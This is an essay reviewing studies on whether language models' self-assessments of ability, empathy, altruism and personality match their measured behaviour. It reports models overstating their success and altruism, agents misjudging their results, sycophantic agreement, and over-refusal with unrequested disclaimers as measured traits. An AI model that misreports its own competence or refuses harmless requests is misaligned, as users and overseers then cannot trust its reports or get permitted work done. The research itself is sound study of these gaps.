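Newer models show some of the same problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Larger and newer models generally weren't better at this, except in the Claude family,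 where overconfidence seemed to fall and AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate solved tasks from failed ones, seemed to rise. The researchers had to switch off reasoning in this experiment because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

Experiencing failure helped only some of the models. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that the model could solve half of them. The model gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. After eight contracts, every model still put its average chance of success above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, which raised its profits, but its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate.

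Longer tasks can make the error larger. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. When asked after finishing the work, the agents overestimated their success rates by as much as 55 percentage points, with a Gemini agent predicting 77% and achieving 22%. In Barkan and colleagues' tests on multi-step software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models also became more overconfident as they worked.

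None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better calibrated. Models' tested ability has improved quickly, but the evidence up to early 2026 doesn't suggest that calibration reliably improves with ability.

### A questionnaire about competence

Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, came closer to asking models for a general self-rating. They gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which measures how strongly people believe they can deal with problems. It has ten statements, such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort", each scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 10 to 40. The models answered it without any task, and again after three mathematics problems, three common-sense questions and three summaries.

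Every model answered all the mathematics and common-sense questions correctly, but the totals differed widely:

| Model | No task | After mathematics | After common sense | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |

When given no task, the small Qwen3-4B gave itself a higher score than GPT-5 gave itself. Qwen3-30B gave itself the lowest possible total, then 30 after solving three problems that every other model also solved. Grok 4 gave itself the highest scores of the ten models, but it missed important details in at least one non-medical summary and made errors on the medical note, where most of the models' mistakes occurred.

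Across three runs, 95% of the item scores were identical, and changing the order of the items rarely changed a total. A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" had more effect in a few cases. Gemma 3 27B, for example, lowered one of its totals from 21 to 10. Overall, the questionnaire shows that a measure can be reliable without tracking ability.

The models averaged 22.9 without a task, about 1.2 human standard deviations below the average of 29.55 for people. This does not necessarily contradict the tendency towards flattering answers, because some of the statements suit people better than chatbots, such as one about staying calm by relying on one's coping abilities. Jackson and colleagues found that models with higher scores explained them in assertive, human-like terms, while models with lower scores were more cautious and stressed that they were not human. The totals may mostly measure this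 difference in manner.

The study is weaker evidence on whether higher self-ratings go with greater ability. All ten models got full marks on two of the three tasks, so their self-ratings couldn't correlate with accuracy there, and three summaries are too few to rank the models. The study does show that equally accurate models can describe their competence very differently. A harder test might still find a relationship between self-ratings and ability.

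### Predicting their own replies

A model with accurate information about its own abilities should be able to predict some of its own behavior. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested this by asking 15 models to predict which words they would list as associations, whether they would answer a risky request, and which of four exam questions they would find harder. The researchers then gave the same models the actual questions in separate sessions.

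Ezra and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and how well it predicted its own replies. Guessing would give 50% on each test. OpenAI's o4-mini did best overall, with 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest general ability according to the researchers' analysis of other benchmarks, averaged 50%, while the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58%.

The difficulty test is the most relevant to intelligence. Of two questions, the harder was the one the model got wrong or, if the results were the same, the one on which it used more tokens. The larger models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60%. Models with reasoning answered 88.2% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 80.1% for similar models without it, but they were no better at judging which questions would be harder for them (68.3% compared with 68.7%).

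Some of the low scores may have other causes. The researchers counted replies in the wrong format as errors, and smaller models gave such replies more often. Predicting how many tokens an answer will take is also an unusual skill, and a model could lack it but still correctly rate itself as good at algebra and bad at law.

### From single answers to a general score

Good calibration on single questions could, in theory, produce a sound general score. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions, giving 90% confidence to 50 answers, 70% to 30 and 40% to 20. The expected number of correct answers is

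50 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.4 = 74

If the 100 questions are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, 74% is a good estimate of the model's overall accuracy.

The question "How intelligent are you?" gives a model no specific questions over which to average its confidence. The model could choose some tasks itself while reasoning, but it might pick famous mathematics problems and leave out charts. Its calibration might not carry over to those tasks either, since Kadavath and colleagues' models were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task. Averaging also can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. If a model is overconfident by 20 points on every question, its average will be 20 points too high.

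Even a perfect estimate of a model's accuracy has to be compared with people's results before it can serve as a score for intelligence. An accuracy of 74% is impressive if typical adults get 40% on the same questions, but poor if they get 95%. The model's confidence in its individual answers doesn't show how anyone else would do.

A model whose confidence in single answers is poorly calibrated could still rate its general intelligence accurately, for example by relying on published benchmark results. That accuracy wouldn't be evidence that the model has privileged access to its own abilities.

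### Old text about older models

A model learns mostly from text that people wrote before it existed, so much of its training text about AI describes weaker systems. That text may include many complaints that chatbots can't do long multiplication, even if the model can do it. A model that bases its self-rating on this text could underestimate itself. In Opper's poll, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked itself against models from 2026, but its answer described it as rivaling "top models like GPT-4", a model from 2023. In experiments by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o replied that it was Claude 2.0, which also suggests that a model's information about its own identity can be outdated or wrong.

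These are only anecdotes, and no study seems to have tested the idea directly. Most of the measured errors are overestimates. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested predicted it would solve more programming tasks than it did, though a model could overestimate itself on specific tasks and still underestimate how it compares with other AI systems. Developers can also add newer information about a model in post-training or in the system prompt, and a chatbot with web search can look up its own benchmark results.

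If outdated text keeps models' self-estimates low as their ability rises, overconfidence should shrink from one generation to the next. It shrank steadily in the Claude models, but not in the GPT or Llama models. The Claude models also seemed to get better at telling which tasks they could solve, which outdated text wouldn't explain. A more direct test would use tasks that older models failed and newer ones can solve. If outdated text is the problem, newer models should be underconfident mainly on those tasks, and giving them current benchmark results should raise their estimates.

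## Self-rated compassion against conduct

Researchers can check a model's claim to intelligence by asking it questions that have right answers. Compassion can't be checked this way, and the word covers several things that don't always occur together, especially in a machine.

### Five things a compassion score could mean

In *An empirical examination of the factor structure of compassion*, Gu, Cavanagh and colleagues (2017) started from a definition with five elements: recognising suffering, understanding that everyone suffers, feeling moved by the person suffering, tolerating the discomfort this causes, and "acting or being motivated to act" to relieve the suffering. Their student data gave this definition some support, although tolerating discomfort may not be a core part of compassion.

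For a chatbot, it helps to separate wanting to relieve suffering from actually relieving it. It also helps to add sounding caring, which isn't on the list but is what users notice first. An imaginary chatbot without feelings could truthfully give itself these scores:

| Meaning of compassion | Score (invented) | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising suffering | 9 | Tests of what people in described situations feel |
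| Feeling moved by it | 0 | No accepted test for a machine |
| Wanting to relieve it | 6 | Choices between helping and some other goal |
| Acting to relieve it | 4 | What happens to the people it talks to |
| Sounding caring | 9 | Readers' ratings of its replies |

The average of 5.6 doesn't show that the scores include both 9s and a 0. The 0 depends on the assumption that the chatbot feels nothing, and nobody has settled whether that is true of language models. The other four scores could stay the same whether or not it feels anything.

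The difference between detecting suffering and reducing it is even clearer in simpler machines. A program that counts distressed posts for a market researcher detects suffering but does nothing about it, and an automatic insulin pump prevents a good deal of suffering without being able to detect it.

Most of the research is about empathy, which overlaps with compassion. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding what someone else feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Cognitive empathy is close to recognising suffering and affective empathy is close to feeling moved by it, but a person can have both and still not help.

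### How well people judge their own empathy

People are even worse at judging their own empathy than their own intelligence. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants, comparing people's ratings of their cognitive empathy with their results on tasks such as recognising emotions. The ratings explained only about 1% of the variation in results, a correlation of about 0.1, compared with 0.30 for intelligence. Of two people picked at random, the one who rates their empathy higher would do better on the task only about 53% of the time, assuming ratings and results are normally distributed.

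Ratings of cognitive empathy also predicted the results no better than ratings of affective empathy did, so people who said they were good at reading others didn't seem to know anything specific about that skill. *Measures of empathy and compassion*, a review of the available tests, gives two possible explanations for the 1% figure. People may have little insight into their empathy, or the questionnaires and the tasks may measure different things.

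*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in conversation. In the experiment, 968 people in the United States comforted a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Other language models then rated the participants on six behaviours, including whether they acknowledged the other's feelings and whether they gave advice nobody had asked for. Participants' ratings of their own general empathy, given before the conversations, explained at most 0.4% of the differences in how well they did.

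Their judgments of their own conversations were hardly better. After a conversation, 87% said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood their partner's pain, but the model raters scored only 9% as having done so effectively. Strict scoring may explain part of that gap. Human judges largely agreed with the model raters about which conversations were better (a rank correlation of 0.75), but that doesn't show that the raters' standard was right. But strictness can't explain why the people who rated themselves highest did no better than the rest.

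Kumar and colleagues also gave some participants brief feedback from an AI coach, which raised their scores by about one standard deviation. A few minutes of coaching presumably didn't make anyone more compassionate, so expressing empathy seems to be partly a skill, separate from feeling it.

People's ratings of their own compassion are only weakly related to their conduct, so matching people is a low standard for chatbots. A chatbot whose score was unrelated to its conduct would do only slightly worse.

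### Questionnaire scores from 11 out of 28 to 61 out of 64

*Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities* (2023) was an early attempt to measure a chatbot's empathy and is now mainly of historical interest. Schaaff, Reinig and Schlippe gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a standard 28-statement questionnaire. It has four parts, each scored from 0 to 28, and one of them, empathic concern, covers compassion and concern for others.

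| Part | ChatGPT | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 11 | 19.04 | 21.67 |
| Perspective taking | 16 | 16.78 | 17.96 |
| Imagining oneself in fiction | 17 | 15.73 | 18.75 |
| Distress at others' troubles | 9 | 9.46 | 12.28 |

ChatGPT scored close to the men's average on three parts and far below it on empathic concern. The paper's summary gives the shortfall in empathic concern as 73% against men and 97% against women, but those percentages are relative to ChatGPT's own score. Relative to the human averages, which is the usual comparison, the shortfalls are 42% and 49%.

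The score of 11 also depends partly on the judgement of three annotators, who matched each of ChatGPT's free-text answers to one of the options. If a reply mainly said that an AI has no emotions, an annotator would probably have had to choose a low option, even if the chatbot consoled people well. In another part of the study, ChatGPT rewrote neutral sentences to express a particular emotion, and the annotators recognised the intended emotion in 55 of 60 cases.

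Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, more deliberately separated understanding from feeling. Between June and November 2024, they gave eleven models two written tests of cognitive empathy and one questionnaire on affective empathy. Three models that could analyse images also took a third cognitive test. On a multiple-choice test of which emotion a situation would cause, GPT-4o got 80% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%. Psychology students in Sydney had averaged 71%.

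The same three models got full marks on a test about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings, but the best human group in the comparison was eight-year-olds. On the third test, recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%, compared with 67% for master's students in Milan. Williams and Rosman conclude that large models consistently outperform humans on cognitive empathy. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that the best models of 2024, which were much weaker than current models, roughly matched educated adults at working out emotions from written descriptions.

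The affective empathy scores were extremely low. On the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 64, GPT-4o scored 14 and five of the other models scored 0. Students average about 44. Half of the questionnaire's statements describe a lack of empathy and are scored in reverse, so a model that answered "never" to everything would score 32. To score 0, a model would have to answer "never" to every empathetic statement and "always" to all the others. It seems more likely that some models refused to answer, or that something went wrong in the scoring.

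This questionnaire measures affective empathy only by asking respondents about it. Williams and Rosman told the models to answer as if evaluating their own emotional experiences, so a model that has learned to deny having feelings would score low however it treats people. They interpret the low scores as a sign that models lack genuine emotional experience. That may be true, but the scores can't show it, because a model trained to claim feelings could score 64 without having any.

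Scores from different years and procedures also vary too much to be plausible measurements of one trait. ChatGPT scored 41 on the Toronto questionnaire in 2023, when annotators interpreted its answers, and GPT-4o scored 14 in 2024. In the therapy study by Khadangi and colleagues, ChatGPT scored between 57 and 61 on an empathy questionnaire, which also has a maximum of 64. A simpler explanation than a change in compassion is that the models interpreted the questions differently or had learned to say different things about feelings.

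### Claimed altruism and chosen altruism

Questions about behaviour avoid some of these problems. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 models' claims about their own altruism with their choices. Altruism means benefiting others at some cost to oneself, so it is closer to wanting and acting to relieve suffering than to feeling moved by it. The models came from nine developers and included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Andric set the temperature to 0.1, which leaves little randomness in the answers.

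Each model rated itself from 1 to 7 on 15 statements, three times each. One statement was about usually encouraging users to do small favours that help someone else a lot. Each model also faced 17 scenarios, three times each, and could answer only A or B. For example, a friend might have $100 to keep or donate, or a free Saturday to spend relaxing or helping a neighbour move. An earlier version of the scenarios failed because it included a balanced third option, which every model chose every time.

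Andric converted both results to percentages. A selection of the models shows how much they varied:

| Model | Self-rating | Altruistic choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 77.1% |
| Mistral Large | 92.2% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.3% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.3% | 56.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 78.5% | 47.9% |
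| **Average of all 24** | **77.5%** | **65.6%** |

Self-ratings exceeded choice rates by an average of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 16.7), and the gap was more than 5 points for 18 of the 24 models. Andric calls this a "virtue signaling gap" and concludes that models systematically overestimate their own altruism.

In a third test, the models sorted words such as "generous", "compassionate" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest. They almost always put the good words under other-interest and the bad ones under self-interest. Since "selfless" and "self-serving" were among the words, this mostly shows that the models know what the words mean. The results didn't significantly predict the models' choices (r = 0.22).

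### Whether the models overstated their altruism

The conclusion about overestimation depends on subtracting a choice rate from an average level of agreement, and these have no unit in common. The models' average self-rating was 5.65 on the scale from 1 to 7. There are two obvious ways to turn it into a percentage:

(5.65 − 1) / 6 = 77.5%

5.65 / 7 = 80.7%

Andric used the first formula, which sensibly turns the lowest possible answer into 0%. The second would widen the average gap from 11.9 points to about 15 and change the verdict on individual models. GPT-4o's gap is 2 points with the first formula, which Andric counts as well calibrated, but 6 points with the second, which would count as overconfident.

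Even the better formula can't turn agreement with a statement into a prediction of behaviour. An answer of 6 to a statement about encouraging small favours indicates fairly strong agreement. The first formula converts this to 83%, but the answer isn't a prediction that the model will choose the altruistic option 83% of the time.

The choice rate also depends on how demanding the scenarios are. Suppose a model rates itself at 77.5% and chooses the altruistic option in 11 of the 17 scenarios, or 65%. If a researcher replaced two of the scenarios in which it chose the selfish option with easier ones in which it chose the altruistic option, its rate would rise to 13 out of 17, or 76%. The gap between the two figures would almost disappear, even though the model and its self-rating had not changed.

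A habit of agreeing could raise the self-ratings as well. Only three of the 15 statements were reverse-worded. A model that answered 7 to every statement without regard to its content would average

(12 × 7 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 5.8

because a 7 on a reverse-worded statement counts as a 1. That converts to 80%, which is higher than the average model's score. Andric mentions agreement with positive statements as one possible cause of the gap, and the questionnaire can't rule it out.

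The choices are also a questionable measure of altruism. Andric framed them as advice to a friend, to stop the models from hedging, and acknowledges that this measures what a model recommends to others rather than what it would give up itself. Someone who advises a friend to keep the $100 may do so out of concern for the friend. In another scenario, a stranger is drowning and the friend can wait for help or swim out. Swimming out counts as the altruistic choice, but it generally goes against water-safety guidance for untrained people, so a careful adviser would lose a point.

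This framing is less of a problem for the comparison than it first appears, because at least ten of the 15 self-rating statements are also about how the model advises people. Both measures therefore cover roughly the same kind of conduct. Neither covers sacrifice by the model, which has no free time to give up.

Researchers could test overestimation more fairly by describing the 17 scenarios to the model in general terms, asking in how many it would recommend the altruistic option, and comparing its prediction with its later choices. Andric also recommends asking models to predict their own behaviour.

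The correlation between self-ratings and choices is more useful than the gap, because it is the same with either formula. Across the 24 models, r was 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is almost the same at 0.37.

The interval includes no relationship between self-ratings and choices, but also a fairly strong one, so this result is not evidence that the two are unrelated. Andric warns that 24 models are too few to detect correlations much below 0.5. Noise in the measures may also have weakened the correlation. Each model's rate comes from 17 scenarios, so changing one answer moves it by about 6 points, and the standard deviation between models was only 8.8 points.

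An individual model's self-rated altruism was a poor guide to how altruistic its choices were. Grok 4 Fast had the second-highest self-rating of the 24 models but ranked fourth from the bottom for its choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most altruistic choices, but its self-rating was only in the middle of the group. Someone using self-ratings to pick the more altruistic of two chatbots would have done, at best, somewhat better than chance.

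### Why warm replies don't confirm the score

People often find chatbots' replies compassionate. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), a University of Cambridge study, collected replies from ChatGPT, Claude and healthcare professionals to nine scenarios, such as calming a patient after a long wait in an emergency department. Thirty people rated the replies from 1 (not at all compassionate) to 5 (very compassionate). ChatGPT and Claude both averaged 4.1, and the professionals averaged 2.6.

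The chatbot replies were from January 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. The professionals were also at a disadvantage because they were crowdsourcing workers who spent 8 to 15 minutes on the whole form, and longer replies tended to get higher ratings. Length alone accounted for about 48% of the variation in average scores.

Larger studies had similar results. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons that used real patients' questions, and AI received higher empathy ratings in 13 of them. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. Nearly all the comparisons used unvalidated rating scales, and the raters were usually not the patients who had asked the questions. In one comparison, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than those of plastic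 surgery staff, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from theirs. In four experiments in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 participants compared AI replies with human ones, including some from expert crisis responders, and rated the AI replies as more compassionate.

These ratings are good evidence that chatbots sound caring. If someone asks a chatbot "How compassionate do your replies sound?", readers' opinions are the right criterion, and a high score may well be accurate. The ratings are much weaker evidence of compassion in its other senses.

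In the highest-rated reply in the Cambridge study, Claude imagined itself on the hospital staff, offered the waiting patient a blanket, water and snacks, and promised to keep them updated personally. The study describes such concrete offers as a good form of support. But Claude couldn't fetch a blanket, so the reply shows that it knows what a compassionate nurse would say, not that it acts compassionately. The lowest-rated reply came from a professional who told a patient, with a brief apology, that the lab needed another blood sample, though a nurse who writes like that may still take the sample gently.

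Ratings also depend on things outside the reply. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, showed 1,454 people a reply to a medical question and told them, sometimes falsely, who had written it. They rated its empathy from 1 to 5:

| Actual writer | Readers told "chatbot" | Readers told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

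Readers rated the chatbot's replies 0.35 points higher when they thought a physician had written them. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies of emotional support by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, that found the same effect for identical AI replies. Only the label changed, so part of the rating reflects what readers assume about the writer. Those assumptions may matter a good deal to readers, as another paper's title indicates: *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

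The wording that readers rate highly is also easy to repeat. Ruben and colleagues found that the chatbot's replies contained more validation and reassurance and seemed much less rushed. Kumar and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, take the supporter's role in their experiment. The models' replies scored highly but resembled each other far more than people's did. A model can learn a reliable way of sounding caring and use it in every conversation, even when it is agreeing with someone's plan to stop taking their medication.

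More fundamentally, these studies can't validate a self-rating because they compared chatbots with professionals and did not collect usable self-ratings from the chatbots. In the Cambridge study, the chatbots responded to questionnaire items about empathy with disclaimers instead of scores, so the study used imaginary scenarios. ChatGPT and Claude also received the same average rating, so there was no difference between them for a self-rating to predict.

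The closest thing to a comparison comes from two studies of GPT-3.5. In 2023, ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 scored far below people on a questionnaire measure of empathic concern, but readers in the Cambridge study rated GPT-3.5's replies well above those of professionals. Anyone relying on the questionnaire would have expected much colder replies. However, the two studies may have used different versions of the model, and one pair of results is weak evidence.

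### Benchmarks of moral concern

Another way to measure compassion is to check whose interests a model considers unprompted. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* describes a public leaderboard from CaML, a group that studies how to make AI more compassionate towards animals. Its main test, ANIMA, gives models practical requests that affect animals and scores the replies on 13 criteria, such as whether the model considers the animals' interests and whether it offers a less harmful alternative. A model that gives detailed plans for a backyard chicken coop without mentioning the chickens' welfare would score poorly.

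A companion test, MORU (Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty), leaves out animals. It has 67 questions, each in English, Malay and Hindi, and other language models grade the replies on 16 dimensions. Most of the questions are about organisms discovered on one of Jupiter's moons, digital minds, or an AI's own values. Only seven are about vulnerable people, so a MORU score is a poor measure of how a chatbot treats a grieving user. The test also rewards qualities that are not compassion in the ordinary sense, such as giving practical answers and being open about trade-offs. In one set of results, GPT-5.2 came first with 84.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 last with 67.6%, and practicality was among the dimensions where they differed most.

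Models rank in a similar order on the two tests. Faunalytics takes this as support for the idea that compassion is a single value that a model can have more or less of. If so, it could be measured with one number. But the two tests have similar criteria, so a model that writes thorough replies and mentions many considerations could do well on both without being more compassionate in general.

The benchmarks measure what a model writes about a moral problem, which is closer to conduct than a self-rating but is still not action. They do show that a model's stated concern may be a poor guide to what it writes by default. According to Faunalytics, nearly any AI will say it cares about animals if asked, yet most models rarely mention animals' welfare unless the user brings it up. Models got nearly perfect scores when CaML showed them the scoring criteria in advance, so they were evidently able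 to include the relevant considerations but usually left them out. A chatbot could therefore truthfully rate its compassion at 9 for what it can do when reminded and at 4 for what it does by default, and the question "How compassionate are you?" doesn't specify which to report.

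## Whether self-descriptions predict behaviour

People who ask a chatbot how compassionate it is may want to know how it will treat them. A score has predictive validity if it predicts something that researchers measure separately, usually later. For example, a drivers' theory test has predictive validity if people with higher marks go on to have fewer accidents. Andric compared claimed altruism with altruistic choices and found weak, uncertain evidence of predictive validity, with a correlation of 0.36. Studies of other traits mostly report weaker evidence.

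### Comparing models, or one model's situations

Researchers can compare different models and check whether those that rate themselves higher also show more of the trait. They can also take a single model and check whether it shows more of the trait in the situations where it claims to. The same self-ratings can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, as three invented chatbots show:

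| Chatbot | Self-rated patience with grieving users | Self-rated patience with angry users | Patient replies to grieving users | Patient replies to angry users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 70% | 90% |
| B | 7 | 5 | 50% | 70% |
| C | 5 | 3 | 30% | 50% |

Someone could rely on these ratings to choose between the three chatbots, because A rates itself highest and is the most patient with both grieving and angry users. But the ratings wouldn't help a user of A decide when to trust it, because all three chatbots say they are more patient with grieving users when they are actually more patient with angry ones.

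Researchers can test a single overall score of 8 for compassion only by comparing models, because the score doesn't show in which situations the chatbot is more or less compassionate.

### Steadier answers, but no better forecasts

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, first examined how post-training changes self-descriptions. They gave six open models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation (controlling oneself and pursuing goals), before and after post-training. The post-trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation, although the change for agreeableness alone was not significant.

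The researchers then gave four tasks to 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, and the rules deducted points for some cards. A word-sorting task measured social bias. To test honesty, the researchers had the model answer factual questions and state its confidence twice, then checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same on review. To measure sycophancy, they asked for the model's view on a moral dilemma, then asked again with a user's opposing opinion included.

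Psychologists know roughly how these behaviours relate to personality in people. Agreeable people, for example, are more likely to give in to others. Han and colleagues ran every model under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition, and looked for the same links. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. The figure was higher for some large models (64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B), but only Qwen3's was clearly above chance.

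Part of this failure may come from the study's design. The study counts a model as a mismatch if it calls itself agreeable but holds firm against users, even if its agreeableness score reliably predicts that firmness. The analysis also fitted each model separately, so it mostly compared a model with itself under slightly different settings. If a model's agreeableness score stays between 4.1 and 4.2 in all 27 runs, there is hardly any variation in the score to compare with its behaviour. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model that scores 4.5 is kinder than one that scores 3.

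Han and colleagues partly avoided this problem by telling the models to be agreeable, which produced large differences in self-description. The instruction changed the models' behaviour much less. A model's questionnaire answers made it easy to tell whether it had received the instruction, but it was nearly impossible to tell from how often the model gave in to users.

### Scenarios that match the statements

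A card game is only loosely related to a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared claims with behaviour that matched them much more closely. They reworded 155 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as claims about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a claim to recommend that upset people do this. They then used a language model to write scenarios in which a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each scenario, and 2,262 scenarios remained after the checks.

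In one scenario, a flash sale for a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking at once, while all ten people who judged the scenario preferred to wait.

The researchers tested 25 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, with twenty replies per scenario. The models answered in their own words but had to recommend one action. For the comparison with self-ratings, the researchers used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model that accurately describes itself as cautious may still recommend a bold action when that action is plainly right.

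Self-ratings often failed to rank the models correctly. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement also did not reliably go with more advice of that kind. For some traits the relationship was negative, which Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret as the lack of a dependable link rather than a real reversal.

Their most quotable result is weaker evidence than the failure to rank models correctly. Every model rated its impulsiveness below the middle of the scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This comparison has the same problem with units as Andric's altruism gap. People were also divided on these scenarios, so recommending the impulsive action 55% of the time may not be unusually impulsive.

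Erratic behaviour also can't explain why the models' self-descriptions failed to capture the advice they gave. Even where people split evenly, a model recommended the same action in more than 90% of its replies on average, so the advice was consistent, at least when the models were forced to choose.

### The case against human questionnaires

These results might be due to flaws in the questionnaires rather than in self-description itself. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) compare a personality test for a language model to a heart rate monitor that may show a number when attached to a robot arm, even though the robot has no pulse.

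They describe the answer X to item i as

X(i) = α(i) + λ(i) ξ + ε(i)

where ξ is the trait, α is the item's starting level, ε is noise and λ is the loading, which says how strongly the trait moves the answer. Suppose λ is 0.8 for people on the statement "I stay calm under pressure". A person one point calmer than another will then answer 0.8 points higher on average. If λ is 0.1 for language models, calmness hardly affects their answers, which may depend instead on how firmly post-training discourages claims about feelings. The questionnaire still produces a score, but the score has little to do with calmness.

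A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same level of a trait give the same pattern of answers regardless of their group. Without it, a 4 from a chatbot and a 4 from a person don't mean the same thing. Sühr and colleagues add that even equal factor loadings for models and people would not guarantee that the scores predict behaviour, because models have no bodies and generally behave differently from people.

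A model can also easily produce a humanlike profile by accident. If it gives the same answer to every item on a balanced questionnaire, it scores exactly 3, and human averages on one questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66.

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on 244 models from 49 families. They found that Big Five items could describe language models adequately only after rewording. Even with the best questionnaire, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. An agreeableness score that is nearly interchangeable with scores for three other traits is little use for predicting agreeable behaviour in particular.

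The 3% also limits how well the scores can predict behaviour. If the rest of the variation were noise, a single score could correlate with behaviour at no more than √0.03, or about 0.17. The true limit is probably higher, because some of that variation may come from ordinary differences between traits, and averaging many answers reduces noise.

### A questionnaire written for chatbots

If borrowed questions are the problem, questions about what chatbots do should predict their behaviour better. Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests, adding unrequested disclaimers and agreeing with users too readily. Each of the 25 models answered every item thirty times, each time in a new conversation.

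Contreras derived the traits from the models' answers rather than from a theory of personality, by looking for groups of items whose scores rose and fell together. This left 100 items in five groups: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging), deference (staying in scope and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution and refusals), boldness (originality and firm opinions) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help). The questionnaire was excellent by the usual standards, with alphas from 0.93 to 0.97 and scores that hardly changed between runs.

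To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 ordinary requests and collected 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300, and three AI judges rated all of them, though no judge rated models from its own developer. The correlations across the 25 models were as follows:

| Trait | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI judges | People's ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
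| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.13** | **0.51** |

If self-ratings and people's ratings both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.09 means that, of two models, the one that rates itself higher on a trait also gets the higher rating from people about 53% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

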